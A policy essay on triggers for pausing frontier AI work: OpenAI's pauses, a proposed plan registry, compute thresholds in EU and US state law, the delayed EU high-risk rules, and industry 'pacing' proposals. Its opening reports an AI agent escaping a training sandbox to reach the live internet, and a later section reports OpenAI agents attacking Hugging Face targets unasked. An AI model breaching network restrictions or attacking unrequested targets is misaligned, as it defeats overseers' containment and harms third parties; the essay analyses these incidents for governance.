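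A gap in network restrictions, not a capability threshold, set off the second pause. An AI agent in a training run was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web, but on 20 September it found the gap and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. OpenAI's safety case, a structured argument that the work was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. OpenAI later reported that the pause ended on 1 October. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reports that by late October the company had decided to train its frontier models without live internet access.

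The September trigger was an event, and events of this kind are much easier to recognise than capabilities. The agent had reached the internet, so the company did not need a laboratory trial to learn that its assumption was false. A company could turn every assumption in a safety case into a trigger and promise to stop whenever one fails, without having to forecast when models will become dangerous. But it would learn of each problem only after a safeguard had failed, so the approach works only if the first failures are mild.

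Both pauses show that a leading company will voluntarily stop important work for at least a week or two, but not that it would stop for months or years, as Karnofsky feared Anthropic's higher levels would demand. Like Anthropic, OpenAI began to revise its policy as a model approached a threshold with expensive requirements. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed. Revising the rules at such a moment may well improve them, but the company has a strong interest in the outcome.

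### A public registry of plans

Both companies wrote their plans alone and could change them alone. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a Scenario Response Registry to make such plans comparable and harder to abandon. An independent panel with rotating members would choose a set of scenarios, and a public authority would keep them in a library. AI companies, cloud providers, government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure would each file an if-then plan for the scenarios that concern them, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The library could be public, while access to the plans might be restricted.

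The authority would compare the filings. It might find that a laboratory's plan for a stolen model relied on a cloud provider to shut down the thief's computers, but that the provider had no plan to do so. Regular exercises would show whether the plans worked. Mengesha argues that companies currently write their policies as if prevention will succeed, so when it fails they will discuss their responses with each other for the first time during a crisis.

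A registry might also ease Anthropic's problem with rivals. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to contribute jointly to avoid a climate catastrophe. When they did not know the danger threshold, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate, because each expected too little from the others. Companies that can read each other's plans have less reason to expect so little of each other. A company could file a promise to pause if two named rivals also paused, and the authority could tell all three when their conditions matched.

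Mengesha would reward good plans with lighter regulation, access to public computing power or the right to bid for government contracts. Companies might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when a trigger they had declared was met. If such a bond had covered Anthropic's promise to pause, the company could still have changed its policy, but the authority could have made it forfeit the money or wait out a notice period.

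The proposal has weaknesses, several of which Mengesha acknowledges. The panel may choose the wrong scenarios, companies may file plans they can't or don't intend to carry out, and regulated companies may gain influence over the panel. Having a plan may also make everyone overconfident. A small version would need only a set of scenarios, some willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises, so one country or a few companies could start without waiting for a global agreement.

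A bond does not settle who decides whether a model has reached a threshold. If the company decides, a larger bond gives it another reason to file vague triggers. Even with a clear trigger, the bond would have to be very large while tests remain ambiguous. In the earlier example, where outsiders had a 20% chance of proving that a company had passed an undeclared threshold, the bond would have to exceed 300 units before the company would expect to lose more by staying silent than by pausing. At a 60% chance of proof, the company would have reason to declare the threshold without any bond. Money spent on independent testers with access to unreleased models might therefore do more than the bond to make companies keep such promises.

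## Computing-power thresholds in European and American law

When a company writes its own threshold, vague wording leaves it free to choose an interpretation, but when a law is vague, an official can later interpret it more strictly than the company did and impose a fine. Legislators and courts therefore value legal certainty, which lets people know in advance what the law requires of them. It also helps officials, because judges are less likely to overturn a penalty when the duty was clear.

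This principle is hard to reconcile with a capability trigger. A trigger such as "a model that could coach a novice through making a biological weapon" describes the danger well, but Anthropic's experience in 2025 showed how hard it can be to tell whether a model meets it. A developer also cannot test a model before training it, and even testing before release may not be enough. The preamble to the European Union's AI Act (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 111*) acknowledges that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market.

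Legislators in Europe, California and New York use compute thresholds, which trigger legal obligations when the computation used to train a model passes a set amount. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call training computation an imperfect proxy for capability. The Commission prefers it for now because it combines a model's size and amount of training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models* reported that when the guidelines appeared, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said they provided "legal certainty" about who has to comply.

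### What a developer knows before training

For many large language models, the Commission accepts a simple approximation of the training computation *C*, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP):

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

Here *P* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens, the fragments of text it learns from. The factor of 6 arises because each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training procedure works out how to correct it. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens,

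*C* ≈ 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That is 3.6 times the European threshold of 10²⁵ and 36% of the American one of 10²⁶. The developer has to choose the model's size and the amount of data before it can reserve the chips, so it knows its legal position before training starts. A model of this size would cross the European threshold at about 4.2 trillion tokens and the American one at about 42 trillion.

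The Commission also allows a second method, which outsiders can use to check the answer. It multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their top speed and the average share of that speed they achieve. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations a second. If the chips averaged half of that, the example would need about 20 million chip-hours, or 12 weeks on 10,000 chips. A regulator could compare that figure with the developer's bills.

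The Commission allows an error of 30% in the estimate. That would put the model somewhere between 2.5 × 10²⁵ and 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so it would stay on the same side of both thresholds. Only developers close to a threshold are left unsure which side they are on. A developer can also forecast how its model will score on capability tests, but it gets the results only after it has paid for training.

### The European rules for the most advanced models

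The AI Act has a chapter regulating general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. As a rule of thumb, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model that meets these criteria but can do only one narrow task, such as transcribing speech, does not count. All developers of general-purpose models must document them, and those whose models pose "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and guard the models against theft.

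In principle, the stricter duties apply to models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission expects the required level to rise as models improve. Because the standard is relative, legislators did not have to forecast how capable the best models would be in 2026 or 2036, but they still had to assume that the danger would come from the most advanced models of the time. A model that can help someone make a weapon in 2026 will be just as able to do so in 2030, when it may be far behind the best.

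Measuring capability against a moving frontier is difficult, so the Act relies on a presumption that any model above 10²⁵ FLOP has high-impact capabilities. The Commission may add benchmarks, but it had specified none when it wrote the guidelines, and crossing a computation threshold was then the only thing that obliged a developer to come forward. The steps, which the guidelines and the European Commission's *Article 52* set out, are as follows:

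1. The developer estimates the computation before the main training run. If the estimate is below the threshold, it keeps counting, because later training may take the model over the line.
2. It notifies the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. This can mean notifying before training has finished.
3. It may argue, with its notification, that the model is an exception. The burden of proof is on the developer, which should supply benchmark results or forecasts of them. It cannot argue that its safeguards make a highly capable model harmless.
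4. The Commission accepts or rejects the argument. The stricter duties apply while it decides, and it can reverse an acceptance if the facts change substantially.

The third step should become easier to use because the standard is relative. The developer of the 400-billion-parameter model might have failed in 2024 to show that the model was behind the frontier, but might succeed in 2027 with the same scores.

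The Commission can place a capable model that falls below the threshold in the stricter class, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The developer may not expect the decision, but its duties begin only when it hears of it. It can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

The designation power has developed slowly. The panel has 60 members and first met shortly before August 2026, a year after the duties began to apply, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026) that an internal document ranked the criteria for designation lower than before on the Commission's list of work for the year.

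The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. Its document *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes a preference for technical discussions with developers, backed by powers to demand access to a model, order it off the market or fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million, which is why developers want clarity about their legal position.

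### California and New York

California's *SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers "frontier models", which are those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, must publish basic information when releasing it and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

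"Large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, have heavier duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime without human supervision or escaping control. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers also have duties but don't face these penalties.

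The computation threshold only determines who has to write a framework. In the framework, each large developer describes how it will decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities and what it will then do. This is an if-then commitment enforced by a fine, but the company chooses the conditions that trigger it and may later change them. A company could drop a threshold from its framework, as Anthropic did in February 2026, if it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days. California's approach gives companies a good deal of legal certainty because they are judged by their own text. It gives the public less certainty, since two companies with equally capable models may have promised different things.

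New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 but objected that its duties lacked "adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the amendments she negotiated and then signed on 27 March 2026. They bring the act close to California's law and give New York's financial regulator broad power to make rules.

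The original act defined large developers as those that had spent more than $100 million on computation for frontier models. The amendment replaced this with a revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The threshold for models is 10²⁶ operations, as in California. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the revenue threshold is also $500 million, that developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and that fines can reach $1 million, or $3 million for later violations. The portal opened on 10 November, and large developers must register by 1 January 2027, when the act takes effect. A similar law, SB 315, starts in Illinois in 2027.

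| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line for models | 10²⁵ FLOP, open to rebuttal | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue test for the main duties | None | Above $500 million | Above $500 million |
| In force | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

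Federal law could displace, or pre-empt, the state laws. On 11 December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstructed a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. New York was still preparing to enforce it in November 2026, when the attorney general announced a dedicated unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The bills in Congress that would set federal rules had not become law by early December.

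California's legislators wrote SB 53 with future federal action in mind. The law does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and the state can let developers satisfy its incident-reporting rules by following federal ones that are at least as strict. Developers therefore know their current duties but are less sure what they will have to do in two years.

### How the number drifts

A compute threshold keeps its meaning only while a given amount of computation buys a given capability. Developers keep finding better training methods, so each capability becomes cheaper. Suppose the computation it requires halves every *h* months. After *t* months, a developer can get what 10²⁵ FLOP used to buy for

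10²⁵ / 2^(*t/h*) FLOP.

The table shows the result for three illustrative rates of progress.

| Computation needed halves every | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 7.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 12 months | 5.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| 8 months | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 4.4 × 10²³ | 5.5 × 10²² |

At the middle rate, after three years a model could use an eighth of the computation to match the capability that the threshold originally marked. At the fastest rate, after five years, it would need less even than the 10²³ FLOP that the Commission uses to recognise a general-purpose model. Anyone who expects a fixed threshold to keep marking the same danger is therefore predicting that training will not become more efficient.

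LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists efficiency, reinforcement learning and distillation among the trends that undermine the European threshold. Both the European and the American rules count reinforcement learning, but they give every operation equal weight, even though one used to practise mathematics or hacking may improve those skills much more than one used to read general text. Reinforcement learning also makes the total harder to predict, since a developer may extend it when the results are good. The model in the example starts at 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and would become a frontier model in California only if later training used another 6.4 × 10²⁵, almost 1.8 times the original amount.

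Distillation means training a model on the output of another, usually larger, one. The guidelines count the computation used to generate private training data, but not the computation used to train the parent model. Suppose a company trains an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, which takes about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. A third of the tokens come from the 400-billion-parameter model. Generating them takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The total is therefore about 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half the European threshold.

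The details of that rule matter a great deal. The Commission also counts discarded data. If the company had generated 50 trillion tokens and kept the best tenth, the total would be about 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the line. If the generated data were publicly accessible, none of the work of producing it would count and the total would drop to 7.2 × 10²³. The small model could be equally capable in all of these cases. (If a company distils its own model, the Commission might regard the result as a later stage of the original, because it defines a model's life broadly.)

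New York's original act addressed distillation directly. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* explains that the act also covered smaller models with similar capabilities if the computation cost more than $5 million. That rule would have included some models that a count of operations misses, but coverage depended on a comparison of capabilities, which a developer can't make with confidence before training.

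None of these counts includes computation at the time of use. A user can let a model work through a problem for an hour instead of a minute, or run many copies that check each other's answers, and get results it would not otherwise produce. The recital the Commission relies on refers to work done to improve a model before deployment. A model may therefore become more dangerous after its release because people can afford to run it for longer, even though its training total stays the same.

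### Why some want a higher number and others a lower one

A fixed threshold also becomes too broad over time, because developers spend more on training each year and more models exceed it without being close to the frontier. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass that threshold within months and wrote that it reflected the technology of 2023.

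The American threshold of 10²⁶ is ten times higher than the European one and covers fewer models, but it too covers more as training computation grows. If the developers of comparable models increased their training computation fourfold each year, more than 30 models would be above 10²⁶ by early 2027, about 20 months after the same number had passed 10²⁵.

Regulators should raise the threshold as spending grows if the law is meant to cover the most advanced models, but lower it as training becomes more efficient if the law is meant to cover models above a fixed level of danger. Europe's definition of high-impact capabilities points towards a higher threshold. So does California's SB 53, which requires state officials to recommend definitions that keep "frontier model" at the frontier. Both laws could therefore stop covering models as dangerous as the ones they originally covered. California's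 legislators acknowledged this when they wrote that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose a catastrophic risk in future and that the state might then need another law.

### Updating the number

Regulators could update the threshold from time to time. The best argument for this is that developers need certainty only for as long as it takes to plan and complete a training run, which is months or a few years. A regulator who announces each change well in advance can give them that certainty and still keep up with the technology. At any given time, the rule is still a single number that anyone can apply.

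California has a sensible procedure for updating its legal definitions. Every year from January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend changes, which the legislature would still have to pass. The department must consider how early a developer can tell whether it is covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Computation and revenue meet these criteria better than capability tests do.

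In Europe the Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, but has been slow to do so. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany were already pressing for a higher number in July 2025 to ease the burden on local firms. Some experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also supported a revision. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, but by April the Commission had not committed to a change. In the official text of 27 July 2026, the threshold was still 10²⁵ (European Commission, *Article 51*).

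That text already included the 2026 amendments to the AI Act, which postponed the separate rules for high-risk systems but left the computing-power threshold unchanged. If the computation needed for a capability halves every year, a year of deliberation leaves the threshold too high by a factor of two.

A formula would avoid the delay. For example, the law could cover every model whose training used at least a tenth of the computation of the largest known run. The threshold would then rise automatically as training runs grew, but a developer could no longer tell whether the law covered its model without knowing what its rivals had done, and a rival's secret training run might move the threshold without anyone noticing. A regulator could restore some certainty by publishing the resulting number once a year. Even then, a model with a dangerous capability could fall below the threshold as the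 largest runs grew.

### Filtering by size and then testing

Another remedy is to use computation only to decide which models to test, and to base developers' duties on the results. Europe and California already do part of this. A European developer can use test results to rebut the presumption, and a large Californian developer must assess its frontier models against its own thresholds.

A compute threshold and a capability test make up for each other's faults when the threshold determines which models are tested. The size of a training run is known early and is hard to dispute, so developers can tell in advance that they will have to submit to testing. A capability test comes late but measures the danger much more directly. The threshold should be set low because a harmless model that exceeds it only undergoes an unnecessary test, while no later step will catch a dangerous model that falls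 below it.

Suppose a low threshold covers 60 models a year, a high one covers 20, and each test costs €1 million. The low threshold then costs an extra €40 million a year, which is worth paying if it lowers the annual probability of a disaster causing €10 billion in damage by more than 0.4 percentage points. The numbers are invented, but the example suggests why a threshold that seems too low for heavy duties may be about right for a test.

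The number of testers may be a tighter limit than money. The Commission's evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If all of them tested only those 60 models for a year, each model would get about seven months of one person's time. Developers could do more of the testing themselves, as they do in California, but then they would be interpreting the ambiguous results that determine how much the law costs them.

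The second stage also reduces legal certainty, because a developer knows that it will be tested but not whether the results will force it to delay a release. Legislators could reduce this problem by naming the tests and passing scores in advance. But published tests soon lose their value, so the regulator would have to keep replacing them and would face the same delays as with the threshold.

Under this approach, legislators still have to predict that dangerous models will keep needing at least as much computation as the filter requires, though this is a more modest forecast than a fixed duty relies on. At the middle rate in the table, a filter set at a tenth of the original level would cover models with the original capability for a little over three years.

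### Regulating large developers

Instead of sorting models, regulators could regulate the companies that build the most advanced ones. LexisNexis described developer-focused rules in 2025 as one possible answer to the weakness of compute thresholds. Such a rule could apply above a revenue threshold. A company knows its revenue without running a test, and auditors can confirm it. Better training methods do not shrink revenue, so regulators would not have to forecast efficiency gains to set the threshold. A rule for the whole company could also cover small distilled models, unreleased models and models that become dangerous when someone runs them for longer, none of which a count of training operations captures well. Many important precautions, such as security against theft and protection for whistleblowers, also apply to a company more than to any one model.

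The main weakness is that a company can be dangerous before it has much revenue. Suppose a start-up has raised $5 billion from investors but has only $100 million in revenue, and trains a model using 2 × 10²⁶ operations. In California it would have to publish basic information and report incidents, but it would not need a framework for catastrophic risk. If its revenue passed $500 million in 2027, the heavier duties would begin in 2028. A delay of up to a year is long in an industry that changes as quickly as AI.

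Legislators could add tests based on investment, or on total spending on computation, as in New York's first version. Either would cover the start-up. But spending is a less stable measure than revenue, because the amount needed to train a dangerous model falls as training becomes cheaper. A revenue test assumes that powerful AI will remain the business of a few large companies. This is plausible on a short timeline, when only such companies can afford the largest training runs, but less so on a long one, after years of better methods have brought the same capabilities within reach of small firms.

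The current American laws gain only part of the benefit, because they add the revenue test to the compute threshold instead of replacing the threshold with it. A company with $50 billion in revenue that has never trained a model above 10²⁶ operations does not count as a frontier developer. Even for a company that does, California requires the framework to cover only its frontier models, and encourages but does not require reports of incidents involving smaller ones. If a large developer distilled its best model into one that took 10²⁴ operations to train, the small model would probably fall outside the framework, however capable it was. To close that gap, California would have to extend the duties to every model a large developer builds, or at least to every one that performs about as well as its frontier models. The second option would bring back the need for capability tests.

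## The European Union's delayed high-risk rules: an event trigger or fixed dates

The AI Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models began on the date legislators had set, but its rules for high-risk systems were delayed, and the European institutions had to choose between setting a new date and letting an event trigger them. The act classifies a system as high-risk by its use, not by the computation that went into it. It lists some high-risk uses, including recruitment, education, biometrics and critical infrastructure. The high-risk rules also cover AI used as a safety component in certain products that European law already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts. The duties for listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for products a year later.

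### Why the standards mattered

The duties are broad. *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, by the law firm Kennedys, lists risk management, data governance, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants cannot tell from the word "accuracy" how to test its product or what result is good enough.

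Technical standards supply that detail. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that a standard creates a presumption of conformity once the EU publishes it in its Official Journal. Authorities then assume that a company following the standard meets the duties it covers. A company can comply without a standard, but it then has to interpret the law itself and defend its interpretation to an inspector.

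The standards were late, and member states had been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules and the bodies that would check some of the systems. The European Commission warned in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), its proposal to amend the act, that these delays could significantly raise compliance costs and slow innovation. The original date had relied on a forecast that was too optimistic about how quickly standards committees and 27 governments would work.

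### The Commission's trigger

The proposal, dated 19 November 2025, tied the start of the high-risk duties to an event:

1. The Commission adopts a decision confirming that "adequate measures in support of compliance" are available.
2. The duties start six months later for listed uses and twelve months later for products.
3. If there is no decision, or it comes too late to make a difference, the duties start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

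The dates in the last step are backstops, which limit how long the duties can wait for the event.

Kennedys points out that the triggering event was the Commission's decision, not the availability of standards. The Commission could count its own guidelines among the adequate measures, so it could both help meet the condition and judge whether it had been met. A narrower trigger, such as the publication of a named set of standards, would have been easy for anyone to verify, but a single late standard could then have delayed every duty until the backstop. The Commission's wording avoided that problem by giving the Commission more discretion.

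The table compares three designs for the listed uses. The decision dates are invented.

| Commission's decision | Trigger alone | Trigger with backstop | Fixed date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2026 | 1 April 2027 | 1 April 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| 1 April 2027 | 1 October 2027 | 1 October 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| 1 October 2027 | 1 April 2028 | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| Never | Never | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |

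If the fixed date is the same as the backstop, the trigger can only make the duties start earlier. The trigger would have affected the listed uses only if the Commission had adopted its decision before 2 June 2027. The amendment became law on 27 July 2026. Even if it had kept the trigger and the Commission had adopted its decision that day, the duties could not have started before 27 January 2027. The choice between a trigger and a fixed date therefore changed the start date for the listed uses by at most about ten months.

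The Commission did not compare the two designs in an impact assessment. It argued that its amendments were technical and that there were no policy options worth comparing. It was wrong about the options, because the Council, which represents the member states, and the Parliament both settled on a different one in March 2026.

### Parliament and Council choose dates

The Council adopted its negotiating position on 13 March 2026, and two parliamentary committees adopted theirs on 18 March. Both positions contained fixed deadlines, according to Inside Privacy's *MEPs Adopt Joint Position on Proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The full Parliament adopted its position on 26 March, by 569 votes to 45 with 23 abstentions. The amendments in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) delete the Commission's decision and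 both transition periods, and keep the backstops as the only start dates. Parliament therefore accepted the longest delay the Commission's plan allowed.

The European Parliament's press release on the committee vote, *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*, justifies the delay by the risk that key standards would miss the August 2026 deadline. It gives predictability and legal certainty as the reasons for fixed dates, as does the release on the full Parliament's vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Parliament also added a recital, a non-binding explanatory passage, calling on the Commission to have the supporting measures ready in time.

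The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), contains no trigger. The duties apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for products. The recitals attribute the postponement to delays with standards and national authorities, and they repeat Parliament's call on the Commission. They give no reason for dropping the trigger, so Parliament's press releases are the clearest official evidence of why it was dropped.

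Legislators set the Commission some deadlines too. It must publish guidelines on AI in regulated products by 1 August 2027, a year before the duties for those products start, and guidance on how companies should monitor their systems after sale by 2 September 2027, only three months before the duties for listed uses start. If the Commission misses either deadline, companies' duties start anyway.

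The law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, six days before the old deadline. In *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, the law firm Garrigues described this as the very last minute.

Negotiators like dates because they can settle on one between two proposals, as the same law shows. Companies whose AI generates images, sound or text have to mark the output as artificial, and the Commission wanted to give systems already on the market until February 2027 to comply. Parliament wanted November 2026, and the final law set 2 December 2026. A similar compromise on the trigger would have required the two sides to agree on what "adequate" meant.

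### The case for and against waiting for readiness

A conditional start is attractive because no one has to guess when the standards will be finished. If the committees work quickly, people who apply for jobs or school places get protection sooner. If the work is slow, companies don't have to spend money on their own interpretation of the rules, which a later standard may contradict.

A company that needs a year to test, document and modify its software cannot wait for a decision that gives it only six months to comply. It has to start earlier, without knowing which standards the Commission will accept, and the trigger was supposed to prevent this. Under the final law, the same company knew in July 2026 that it had 16 months. A conditional start works well only if the transition period is at least as long as most companies need to comply, but a longer period would have reduced or eliminated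 the time that the trigger could save. With a 12-month transition for listed uses, for example, the Commission would have had to act before 2 December 2026 to bring the duties forward at all.

A moving start date would also have moved the cut-off for an exemption. Under the final law, a high-risk system is exempt if its first unit was lawfully on the market before the duties began, until someone changes its design significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Under the event trigger, a company planning a launch in the summer of 2027 would not have known in 2026 whether its product would be exempt.

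An event trigger lets whoever controls the condition decide how long the delay lasts. The Commission could have brought the duties forward by declaring the available guidance adequate, or done nothing and let the backstop take effect. Companies and governments would have had good reason to lobby it either way. Company experts also help to write European standards, so some of the firms that would have to comply could have postponed their duties by working slowly. The backstops limited this influence to the months before December 2027 and August 2028, and without them the duties might never have started.

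Whether the trigger was worth these problems depends on how likely an early decision was. Suppose there was a 40% chance that the Commission would bring the duties forward, by five months on average. The trigger would then have gained an average of two months of protection, and legislators would have had to weigh that against the uncertainty for every company covered. The 40% is invented, but an early decision was probably not very likely, because the standards were already late. Parliament and the Council therefore had fairly good reason to prefer fixed dates.

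### What a second date costs

The new dates, like the old one, rest on a guess about when the standards will be ready. In July 2026 the Commission's guidance on which systems count as high-risk was still a draft, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. If the standards are not ready by December 2027, companies will have to comply without the presumption of conformity, or legislators will have to postpone the duties again.

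Companies also have to believe a fixed date for it to help them plan. For the eight months between the Commission's proposal and the final law, they didn't know whether the August 2026 deadline would hold. Companies that prepared on time paid for work they did not yet need, while those that gambled on a postponement saved the money. Both will remember this when the next deadline approaches. Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that European banks were pleased with the extra time.

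The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo is less impressed by the changes. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls them more cosmetic than real and concludes that the EU only gained time. Raposo thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems, and neither a trigger nor a later date would answer that objection. Supporters of the duties could also complain that the delay's effects will last beyond December 2027, because systems launched during the extra 16 months can stay exempt for as long as their design remains much the same. Many of these systems may lose the exemption soon because companies update AI products often, but a company that wants to keep it has a reason not to improve its system.

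### Backstops for capability triggers

After the Commission proposed a latest date, the other institutions adopted it as the only date. People who design a trigger with a latest date should therefore choose one that they could accept as the actual start. They should also expect opponents of the duty to argue that the trigger should be removed to provide certainty.

The European case is weaker evidence about triggers that depend on what AI can do. The Commission's condition was about whether the authorities were ready, so it would have been met or missed at the same time however capable AI had become. Such a trigger can even postpone the duties as the danger grows, if AI changes so fast that committees have to keep rewriting their standards. A delay matters less for software that ranks job applicants, which can treat people unfairly without any new capability, than for a model that might help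 someone make a weapon. A capability that doubled every four months would grow sixteenfold in 16 months, the length of the delay for listed uses.

With a capability trigger, a backstop date would protect against a different failure, in which tests miss a dangerous capability or a company disputes the results until it is too late. A law could require independent security inspections as soon as a model passes a capability threshold or from 1 January 2031, whichever comes first.

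The backstop makes the law depend on a forecast of AI progress again. A 2031 backstop would come in time in roughly 80% of cases under Ord's estimate of about a 20% chance of transformative AI within five years. It would be years too late in at least 35% to 65% of cases under the AI Futures Project's November figures. Moving it to 2027 would help on the shortest timelines but would impose the duty decades early if transformative AI arrived in 2050. That might be tolerable for incident reports or inspections. Halting development decades early would be a very heavy burden, so a law that used a capability trigger for a halt would probably have to omit the backstop and rely on the tests.

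## Proposals to pace frontier AI by measured capability

A rule that halts development at a given capability needs a measure of that capability that rival companies accept. In the second half of 2026, people at the leading AI companies began to propose such measures. Their aim, which they called "pacing", was to slow but not stop the companies' most advanced work so that safety research could keep up.

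### From a petition to company proposals

In July, employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,386 signatures. They warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that capability could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control it. They noted that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need, but they did not ask for a slowdown itself. The request depends little on timelines, because these tools would be useful in either 2027 or 2040. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that companies should start designing them before the government gets involved.

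On 6 September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and another of the signatories, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra three days earlier, as The Next Web noted in *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

In the same month, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could hijack computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of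 billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei's plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Like Karnofsky, Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much. He believes an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

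The September essays did not settle what would trigger a slowdown. On 22 November Pachocki proposed a limit based on how well models predict text. On 30 November Amodei proposed a waiting period before a company uses a new model to build the next one. The same day OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argue both for building smarter AI and for limiting how capable it becomes relative to people. They want the limits to evolve and developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. The criticism is fair for a principle with no numerical limit and no one to judge compliance, but Altman and Brockman rely on Pachocki's proposal, which is more specific.

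### What pretraining loss measures

Developers build a language model in two main stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text at the end of pretraining.

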